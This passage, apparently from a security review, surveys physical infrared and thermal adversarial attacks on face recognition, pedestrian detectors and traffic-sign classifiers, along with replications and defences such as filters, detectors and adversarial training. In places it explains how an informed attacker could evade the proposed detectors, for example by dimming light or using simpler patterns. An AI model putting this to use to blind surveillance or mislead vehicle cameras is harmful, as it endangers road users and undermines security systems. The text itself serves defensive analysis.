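Two tests that count people in images can still calculate the success rate differently. Zhu, Huang and colleagues divide the number of people missed by the total number in the images, whereas Niu and colleagues divide the drop in the number detected by the number detected before the attack. If a detector finds 60 of 100 people normally and 36 under attack, the first formula gives 64% and the second 40%.

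The papers also use different thresholds, from 0.3 for the tunable patch to 0.7 for the coat, and a ranking of the attacks could reverse if all were tested at the same threshold. Comparison tables also mix success rates from simulations, like the cap's, with rates from filmed tests. The choice of detector can matter more than any of these differences, as it did for Chen and colleagues' patches, and the detector in an installed product may be unlike any in the papers.

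Dela Cruz and colleagues sort tests into five stages:

1. Digital tests on a single model
2. Laboratory tests of a physical carrier at short range
3. Changes of distance, camera and image processing
4. Tracking over many frames
5. Visible and thermal cameras together, including attacks that the wearer can switch on

They judge from the literature, not from a new measurement, that most papers cover the early stages and far fewer cover all five. This fits the studies of infrared attacks. The coat tests cover distance and weather, which are part of the third stage, but not tracking. Wei, Huang and colleagues measured how often visible and thermal detectors failed together but counted frame by frame, so they reached the fifth stage without the fourth. The stages are therefore more useful as a checklist than as a sequence.

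Their review also considers how realistic the carrier is. A board of bulbs in front of the chest may stop software from detecting a pedestrian, but a nearby guard will notice it, whereas a coat with insulation inside could go unnoticed at a staffed entrance. Two attacks with the same success rate can therefore pose very different risks.

### Replications and tests on commercial products

The most thorough replication tested printed attacks on signs. Since no code was public, Wang, Xie and colleagues rebuilt three attacks from the papers and consulted the original researchers. On the same kinds of model and at the same distances as the originals, the rebuilt attacks succeeded in 60.5% of cases (originally 63.5%), 84.5% (originally 60.5%) and 98.7% (originally 98.8%).

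The results on cars were very different. Of 30 combinations of attack, substitute model, sign and car, 28 never worked. The other two, both on the stop sign and the same car, worked in all three runs. The overall success rate was 6.67%, whereas the original papers reported an average of 51.6% on models other than those used to compute the attacks. A low published rate doesn't guarantee safety either, because one of the two successful attacks had a published transfer rate of only 18.9%.

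Wang, Zhou and colleagues cite 26 papers that tested attacks on face recognition in the laboratory, where researchers photograph the wearer and feed the pictures to a model or an online service. They cite four that tested complete products, such as phone unlocking systems. Those four used makeup, stickers or masks, and none used infrared light.

Older methods have tended to do poorly in independent tests. Wilber, Shmatikov and Belongie (2016), in *Can we still avoid automatic face detection?*, tried to evade Facebook's face detector and found that modern detectors often located faces even when clothing partly covered them. Petrelli, Dulake and colleagues (2026), in *Design-driven Deception of Face Recognition*, tested disguises in real life and concluded that attacks that alter digital pictures work well but don't capture the complexity of live face recognition.

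Independent replications of infrared and thermal attacks seem to be rare. Most retests come from groups with a competing method, and their results can differ greatly from the original results, as they did for the near-infrared glasses.

Tests on complete commercial products are also scarce. Apart from the Tesla demonstrations of 2021, the clearest example is *Red Bleed* (Hu, Wang and Chang, 2025), which fooled a widely used corporate face login system by playing video on a custom display that near-infrared cameras can record. Its claim is limited to systems without advanced anti-spoofing, so the result may not apply to a phone that also measures the depth of a face.

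## Filters and other countermeasures

An owner whose system fails a test can change the camera, the software, or what the system does when the software's output is uncertain. Changing the camera to block infrared is the strongest measure where possible, because light that never reaches the sensor can't mislead the software. Many cameras need infrared to work, so their owners depend on software defences, few of which have been tested against an attacker who knew about them.

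### What a filter stopped

The clearest test of an infrared-cut filter comes from Kühr and colleagues (June 2026). The filter made their spinning infrared display, described earlier, vanish from the pictures of a Sony IMX708 sensor. Without the filter, two classifiers (ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt small) misread the sign in every image. With it, both read the sign correctly in every image, with an average confidence of about 93%. The results were the same whether the display drew a full circle or two sectors. They don't give the number of images or the distances, but the result is what physics predicts, and other software behind the same filter should benefit just as much.

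An imperfect filter can still be useful. In the earlier contrast example, a lamp raised an unfiltered camera's signal by a third. Behind a filter that passes 1% of near infrared, the same lamp raises it by 0.5%, and the attacker would need about 67 times as much light to restore the original contrast. That is hard to do on a traffic sign, but easier with a laser pointed into the lens from half a metre away.

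An infrared-cut filter blocks only infrared, so it doesn't stop attacks that use visible light. Kühr and colleagues also built a visible-light version of their display. Its blue, cyan and magenta circles made the software misread a stop sign in every frame at all four distances from 5 to 20 metres. Red, green and yellow circles never worked at 5 metres and worked erratically beyond it. The filter also passes light from the flickering room lamps that Fang and colleagues used against face recognition. It does, however, force attackers to use light that drivers and passers-by may notice.

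### What a filter costs

A filter makes the camera worse in the dark. In the notation used earlier, an unfiltered sensor collects visible light $A$ and near infrared $N$, while a filtered one collects only $A$. To record an equally bright picture, the filtered camera has to expose for longer by a factor of

$$\frac{A+N}{A}.$$

Under white LED street lamps, $N$ is close to zero and the filter barely reduces the signal. On a road lit by halogen headlamps, $N$ might be three times $A$, and a 10-millisecond exposure would have to increase to 40 milliseconds to compensate. A car at 50 km/h moves 14 centimetres in 10 milliseconds and 56 centimetres in 40, so signs and pedestrians would blur. Amplifying the signal instead of lengthening the exposure would add noise.

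Zimmer and colleagues consider filters impractical for cars, partly for this reason and partly because infrared helps cameras detect lane markings. Neither they nor Kühr and colleagues measured how much worse a filtered camera performs at night. The drawbacks of filters are therefore supported only by general arguments, although their benefit was tested directly.

Price is another objection. Zimmer and colleagues note that Tesla sold over 600,000 cars in the United States in 2023, each with numerous cameras. At six cameras per car, equipping them all would take 3.6 million filters a year. These would cost $360 million at $100 each, the lower price given in an earlier study, or $3.6 million at $1 each, a price chosen here only for comparison. Whether the objection is serious depends on the actual price at that volume, which none of the studies gives.

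Retrofitting a filter is harder than fitting one at the factory, and Kühr and colleagues think it may be infeasible in cars already on the road. Changing the filter also changes the colours that the software receives, so a network trained on unfiltered pictures may need retraining.

Security cameras use a movable filter that blocks infrared by day and moves out of the way in dim light. It would do little to protect a car from infrared attacks on signs, because those work best in dim light. A carmaker could instead put a fixed filter on one of several forward cameras and use that camera to read signs. The other cameras would keep their night vision, and a sign that looked different in the filtered camera's images would be a warning of a possible attack. Nobody seems to have tested this arrangement against the sign attacks.

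Changing the signs doesn't look promising as a defence. Zimmer and colleagues covered a speed limit sign with infrared-absorbing films, which made it considerably harder to recognise in ordinary daylight.

### Feasible for some cameras

The 2018 lamp-cap study called filtering infeasible, partly because night vision needs infrared light and partly because filters for face-login cameras would cost too much. Fang and colleagues considered it feasible, and it is for some cameras but not others.

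The argument about night vision also applies to security cameras that use their own lamps in the dark. If such a camera has a movable filter, its owner can light the entrance with ordinary lamps so that the filter stays in place at night. This uses electricity and makes the camera's surroundings conspicuous, but it removes the infrared attack and gives the recognition software a colour picture. The owner should check at what light level the camera switches, because a lamp that is slightly too weak leaves it in night mode.

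The 2018 argument about price is weaker. The study gave no price, and a face-login system that uses an ordinary colour camera does not need near infrared. For such a system, the 2026 comparison suggests that a filter is the right defence.

### When the attack and the signal share a band

A camera with active illumination has to let in its own infrared light, so a filter can't block an attacker's light at the same wavelength. Filters help even less on thermal cameras. Skin at 32 °C radiates most strongly at a wavelength of about 9.5 micrometres, and a cold patch at 24 °C at about 9.8 micrometres. Both emit across the camera's whole band, so no filter can remove the patch and leave the person.

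One option for near-infrared cameras is a band-pass filter, which admits only wavelengths close to those of the camera's own lamp. A filter centred on 850 nanometres would block a 785-nanometre laser, a 940-nanometre lamp and most of the infrared in sunlight, but it would still admit light from an 850-nanometre security lamp.

The filter also can't be as narrow as one might like. Band-pass filters of the usual layered type shift towards shorter wavelengths when light arrives at an angle $\theta$:

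$$\lambda(\theta)=\lambda_0\sqrt{1-\left(\frac{\sin\theta}{n}\right)^2},$$

where $\lambda_0$ is the wavelength for light that arrives straight on and $n$ is the filter's effective refractive index. With $n=2$, a filter centred on 850 nanometres shifts to 823 at 30 degrees. A wide-angle camera therefore needs a band tens of nanometres wide, or its picture will darken towards the edges.

The other option is to take one picture with the camera's lamp on and the next with it off, and subtract them. In the earlier formula for pixel brightness, with $E$ for the camera's light, $L$ for any other light, $\rho$ for the share that the surface returns and $g$ for the exposure setting, the subtraction gives

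$$g(\rho E+L)-gL=g\rho E.$$

Subtracting the picture taken with the lamp off from the one taken with it on cancels the attacker's light, unless that light saturates the sensor. In the earlier forehead example, with $\rho=0.5$, $E=1$ and $g=240$, an attacker who adds $L=0.4$ raises the forehead's value to 216 with the lamp on and 96 with it off. The difference is 120, the same as without an attack. With $L=1$, the lamp-on value reaches the sensor's limit of 255 and the lamp-off value is 240, so the difference falls to 15 and the face nearly disappears.

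Subtraction also requires the face to stay still and the attacker's light to stay equally bright between the two pictures. A person walking at 1.4 metres per second moves nearly 5 centimetres in the 33 milliseconds between frames, and a flickering lamp may be brighter in one picture than in the other.

Neither option helps against materials that change how the camera's own light returns, because these alter $\rho$ itself. Xie and colleagues' ink, for example, worked on cameras that already filtered for 850 nanometres. Subtraction is sound in principle, but the studies of lamps, lasers, ink and printed glasses do not appear to have tested it.

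### Counting shapes on a sign

Software defences look for signs of an attack, train the network to withstand it, or try to remove it from the picture. Zimmer and colleagues took the first approach to detect their infrared shadows on traffic signs. An unaltered sign has few distinct shapes, such as a rim, a background and some digits, and the shadows add many more. Their detector uses Segment Anything, a large network that outlines every separate region of a picture, and treats the sign as manipulated if the number of regions exceeds a threshold.

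The table compares this detector with existing defences.

| Defence | Test pictures | Unaltered signs handled correctly | Attacks that still worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Simulated | 98.76% | 95.16% |
| Smoothing over a larger region | Simulated | 95.35% | 67.72% |
| Smoothing over neighbouring pixels | Simulated | 96.56% | 61.77% |
| Adversarial training | Simulated | 98.67% | 62.89% |
| Counting shapes, stationary camera | Filmed | 100% | 2.05% |
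| Counting shapes, moving car | Filmed | 96.63% | 25.3% |

The first four rows come from simulated infrared light at 10 lux, where the attack is strongest, and the last two come from filmed signs. The table is therefore not a fair comparison, although Zimmer and colleagues conclude from it that their detector beats the others by a substantial margin.

Their headline figure is an F1 score of up to 99%. F1 combines precision $p$ and recall $r$, here for alarms instead of boxes:

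$$F_1=\frac{2pr}{p+r}.$$

In the driving test, the detector missed 25.3% of 1,158 manipulated frames and raised a false alarm on about 16 of 476 normal ones. Its precision was therefore about 98% and its recall about 75%, for an F1 of 85%. The high precision depends on the test having more than twice as many manipulated frames as normal ones. On real roads almost every sign is normal, so most alarms would be false. At 30 frames per second, a false-alarm rate of 3.4% means about one false alarm for every second that a normal sign is in view.

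The stationary test included only 54 normal pictures. No false alarms in 54 pictures is still consistent with a true rate of about 5%.

The detector also used a threshold of 22 shapes for the stationary pictures and 9 for those from the car, because a distant sign shows fewer shapes. Zimmer and colleagues chose both thresholds using the same pictures they used to measure the results. A car approaching from 30 metres would need a threshold that changes with the size of the sign and works on signs that were not used to set it.

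More importantly, the manipulated pictures came from the team's earlier attack experiments, so they were not designed to evade the detector. An attacker who knew about the detector could search for patterns with fewer shapes, though these might succeed less often. Some existing attacks probably evade the detector already, because the spinning display adds only one bright disc to a sign and a laser adds only one spot.

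Zimmer and colleagues also explain why several existing defences don't suit their attack. PatchCleanser covers parts of the picture in turn and checks whether the model's answer changes, assuming that covering a patch restores the correct reading. But their pattern extends over the whole sign, and covering part of a speed limit sign may hide the digit that matters. Detectors that look for the grainy speckle of laser light miss the attack because it uses an ordinary lamp.

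### Looking for the colour of infrared

Kühr and colleagues wrote a program that detects infrared displays by the magenta tint that infrared leaves on their sensor. It finds every overexposed area in the picture and examines the pixels around it. In each colour channel, it counts the pixels within the five highest brightness levels. If the red and blue counts are both higher than the green count, it reports an infrared display.

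They ran it on more than 180,000 images from their attack tests. It raised only two false alarms in about 27,000 normal images, or one for every seven and a half minutes of video at 30 frames per second. The share of attacks it detected varied widely:

| Test | Attacks detected |
|---|---|
| Stop sign at night | 98.89% |
| 15-centimetre display | 98.30% |
| 30 km/h sign at night | 89.08% |
| Stop sign | 79.25% |
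| 30 km/h sign | 78.39% |
| Stop sign, poor position | 68.51% |
| 30 km/h sign, 10-centimetre display | 66.26% |
| 30 km/h sign, 20-centimetre display | 55.45% |

The low false-alarm rate may not hold on the road. The normal images show the same few signs in the same places with the display switched off, and they contain few things that could confuse the program, such as neon signs or lens flare at sunset.

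The rule is also specific to the sensor, as Kühr and colleagues acknowledge when they call it a proof of concept. It might miss the redder tint that Zimmer and colleagues saw under their 808-nanometre lamp, and an attacker who knew the rule could dim the light until nothing in the picture was overexposed. Kühr and colleagues tested neither case.

The 2018 cap study had already stated that its software could detect infrared spots on faces and that a face recognition system could screen pictures in the same way. But the software compared a photograph taken with the lamps off to one taken with them on, and it used information about which spots to expect. A camera at a door usually has only the photograph with the lamps on.

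Without a reference picture, a program could search the face for unusual purple or red areas, but make-up and coloured lighting also produce these. The search would not work at night, when a security camera records in black and white. The study gives no detection or false-alarm rates, so the proposal is only a starting point.

### Training on altered pictures

Adversarial training adds attacked pictures to the training data so that the network learns to answer correctly despite the attack. In *Thermal Topology Collapse*, it reduced the success rate of thermal cold patches far more than any other defence tested. The researchers retrained YOLOv3 on patched and normal pictures in a ratio of five to one, which cut the share of people hidden by the simulated attack from 86.21% to 28.16%. When they computed a new pattern against the retrained detector, as an informed attacker would, it hid 36.89%.

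This is one of the few tests of a countermeasure against an attacker who adapts, and the defence kept most of its benefit. However, the attacker used the same search and the same kind of pattern, so a longer search or a different carrier, such as warm bulbs, might make the attack more effective.

Retraining may also have made YOLOv3 better at finding people in this dataset, because its original training pictures came from another one. The rates are consistent with the detector being able to find 87 people before retraining and 103 afterwards. Retraining on the same pictures without patches would have separated the two effects.

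Adversarial training can also make a detector less accurate on images that haven't been attacked. *Knowledge-Guided Adversarial Training for Infrared Object Detection via Thermal Radiation Modeling* (Zhao, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) compared training methods on M3FD, a collection of infrared street scenes. The figures below are one detector's average precision, averaged over object types, after two forms of training from earlier work.

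| Training | Normal pictures | Five attacks that alter every pixel | Blurred pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 71.3% | 8.4% to 10.5% | 47.6% |
| Adversarial, aimed at wrong labels | 49.2% | 33.4% to 38.9% | 36.2% |
| Adversarial, aimed at misplaced boxes | 47.9% | 26.7% to 38.3% | 33.3% |

Adversarial training more than tripled the detector's accuracy under most of the attacks, but lowered it by more than 20 points on normal pictures and also reduced it on blurred ones. A camera that faces an attacker once a year and fog every week is worse off with this training. The loss may be smaller when training covers only patches or lights that somebody could build. The sign classifier in the earlier table lost only 0.09 points on normal signs.

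Zhao and colleagues try to reduce the cost by using the fact that some things are usually warmer than others. Under different weather, the grey levels of cars and people change, but their order often stays the same. For every training picture, the program ranks the types of object and the background by average grey level, once using the true boxes and once using the detector's boxes. It compares the two rankings with Spearman's rank correlation,

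$$\rho_s=1-\frac{6\sum_k d_k^2}{K(K^2-1)},$$

where $K$ is the number of items and $d_k$ the difference between the two ranks of item $k$. If the detector swaps the first two of three items, the sum is 2 and $\rho_s$ is 0.5. Each picture then counts in training with the weight

$$w=1-\ln(\beta\rho_s+1).$$

With $\beta=0.5$, a picture with the right order has a weight of 0.59 and one with the order reversed has a weight of 1.69, so training concentrates on pictures where the detector's boxes conflict with the heat in the scene. Another weight slightly favours pictures whose order is reliable.

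The method reportedly improves accuracy on both normal and attacked pictures, with an average gain of 9.0% over the next-best method for one detector on FLIR's street pictures. Its benefit against a physical patch is less clear. Suppose a person has an average grey level of 180 against a background at 100, and a black patch covers a quarter of the body. The average drops to 135, so the person is still brighter than the background. On a hot day, when the person starts at 120, the average drops to 90 and the person becomes darker than the background. A rule based on people being brighter than the background is therefore least reliable when thermal contrast is already poor.

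### Removing the patch

Other defences try to clean the picture before the detector receives it. *Real-world Adversarial Defense against Patch Attacks based on Diffusion Model* (2024) lists several that researchers have applied to infrared patches, including JPEG compression, reducing the number of grey levels and smoothing. These work best on fine, speckled patterns, which a thermal patch made of cold blocks does not have.

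Median smoothing replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood, which deletes any detail that fills less than half of that neighbourhood. In the earlier example of a thermal camera, a 7-centimetre cold block covers about 7 by 7 pixels at 5 metres. Deleting it takes a neighbourhood of 11 by 11 pixels, and cold blocks close together need an even larger one. Smoothing on that scale also erases hands and blurs the outline of anyone farther away.

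Inpainting removes a suspicious area and fills it in from its surroundings. In the tests in *Thermal Topology Collapse*, the patches hid 86.21% of people without inpainting and 66.09% with it. The researchers suggest that smooth cold shapes blend into the body, so the software removes only part of them and may damage real heat cues. Their test doesn't separate these causes. The attacker had not prepared for inpainting, and one who had would probably do at least as well.

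The 2024 paper uses a diffusion model, a network trained to turn noise into realistic pictures, and presents its defence as the first to cover both colour and infrared images. Zhao and colleagues describe this type of defence as finding the attacked region and restoring it. In principle, a network that has learned what a warm torso looks like should fill the gap better than simple inpainting. It could also draw a torso where there is only a warm pipe, so a test should count false alarms as well as recovered people.

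### Comparing cameras and frames

Dela Cruz and colleagues describe the defences for surveillance as fragmented and recommend several partial checks instead of one general fix. A hardened detector would handle single frames, a check over time would flag broken tracks and sudden changes of identity, and a third check would flag disagreement between visible and thermal cameras. Dela Cruz and colleagues drew these proposals from the literature and report no tests of them.

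An alarm based on disagreement between the cameras could detect a thermal patch. Suppose each camera misses an ordinary person in 10% of frames and the misses are independent. The cameras then disagree in $2\times0.1\times0.9=18\%$ of frames. If somebody wears a patch that hides them from the thermal camera in 80% of frames, disagreement rises to 74%. A single frame is weak evidence of an attack, but the higher rate would stand out within a few seconds.

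Checking whether the visible-light and thermal cameras agree can flag a lasting disagreement when there is no attack. Glass is opaque to thermal infrared, so only the visible-light camera can detect a person standing behind a window. Dark streets also cause lasting disagreement. The check also misses attacks that fool both cameras, because neither detects the person.

Checks over time can catch an attack only if the classifier's reading changes. They might catch the spinning display, because many classifiers read the sign correctly once the car is close. Zimmer and colleagues expect them to do little against infrared shadows, because the misreading of their speed limit sign barely changed during an approach, and these checks can't tell a consistent misreading from a correct one.

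For either check, the owner has to decide what should happen when it raises an alarm. If a car brakes whenever its software detects a possible infrared attack, anyone with an infrared lamp can stop it. It is safer to warn the driver and fall back on the map, if the map is up to date.

### Liveness checks and people

Liveness checks are a good defence against the infrared-emitting display that fooled a corporate face login system, and a depth sensor would make that attack harder still. They help less against lamps, ink or glasses, because the wearer is a live person with a real face. A depth measurement might expose an impersonator whose face is shaped differently from the user's, but it can't identify somebody who only wants to avoid recognition. Asking people to turn their heads isn't enough either, because the ink still worked in most frames when the wearer did this.

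For a door or a phone, a second proof of identity, such as a card or code, limits the damage from impersonation, whatever light or material the attacker used. For a gate that checks faces against a blacklist, the rule for uncertain cases matters most. If staff check everyone whose face the gate can't detect, an attacker gains nothing by avoiding detection. A site with 5,000 visitors a day whose gate fails to detect 1% of faces would need 50 of these checks a day.

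A person watching the infrared picture can also notice signs that software misses, such as glare around a head, dark patches on a cheek or cold squares on a coat. Staff could review a sample of the recordings, especially those in which a track breaks off in the middle of the picture. Reviewers need to see the camera's own picture and some examples of attacks.

The table combines these measures for each type of camera. Each measure changes the system, so the owner has to repeat the relevant tests afterwards.

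| Camera type | Recommended measures | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Colour camera with a fixed infrared-cut filter | Check that the filter blocks near infrared up to 1,000 nanometres; retrain the software on visible patches | Visible patterns and light; a strong infrared source close to the lens |
| Day-night camera with a movable filter | Light important areas with visible lamps so that the filter stays in place; send undetected faces to staff; review night recordings | In night mode, added infrared light and clothing that reflects or absorbs the camera's light |
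| Colour camera without a filter, including some vehicle cameras | Fit a filter where night vision allows, or to one camera of several; compare signs with a map; treat software detectors as a warning only | Existing vehicles are hard to retrofit; visible attacks; detectors untested against informed attackers |
| Near-infrared camera with its own illumination, such as for face login | Admit only the lamp's wavelength; subtract pictures with the lamp off; check depth; require a second proof of identity | Ink, glasses and other materials that change reflection; light strong enough to overexpose the sensor |
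| Thermal camera | Retrain on patched pictures and check accuracy on normal ones; add a visible camera; have guards watch the thermal picture | New kinds of pattern; low contrast in hot weather; darkness, if the second camera needs visible light |
| Visible and thermal cameras together | Run independent detectors and let either raise the alarm; record lasting disagreement; synchronise the cameras | More false alarms; attacks that fool both cameras at once; times when only one camera is useful |
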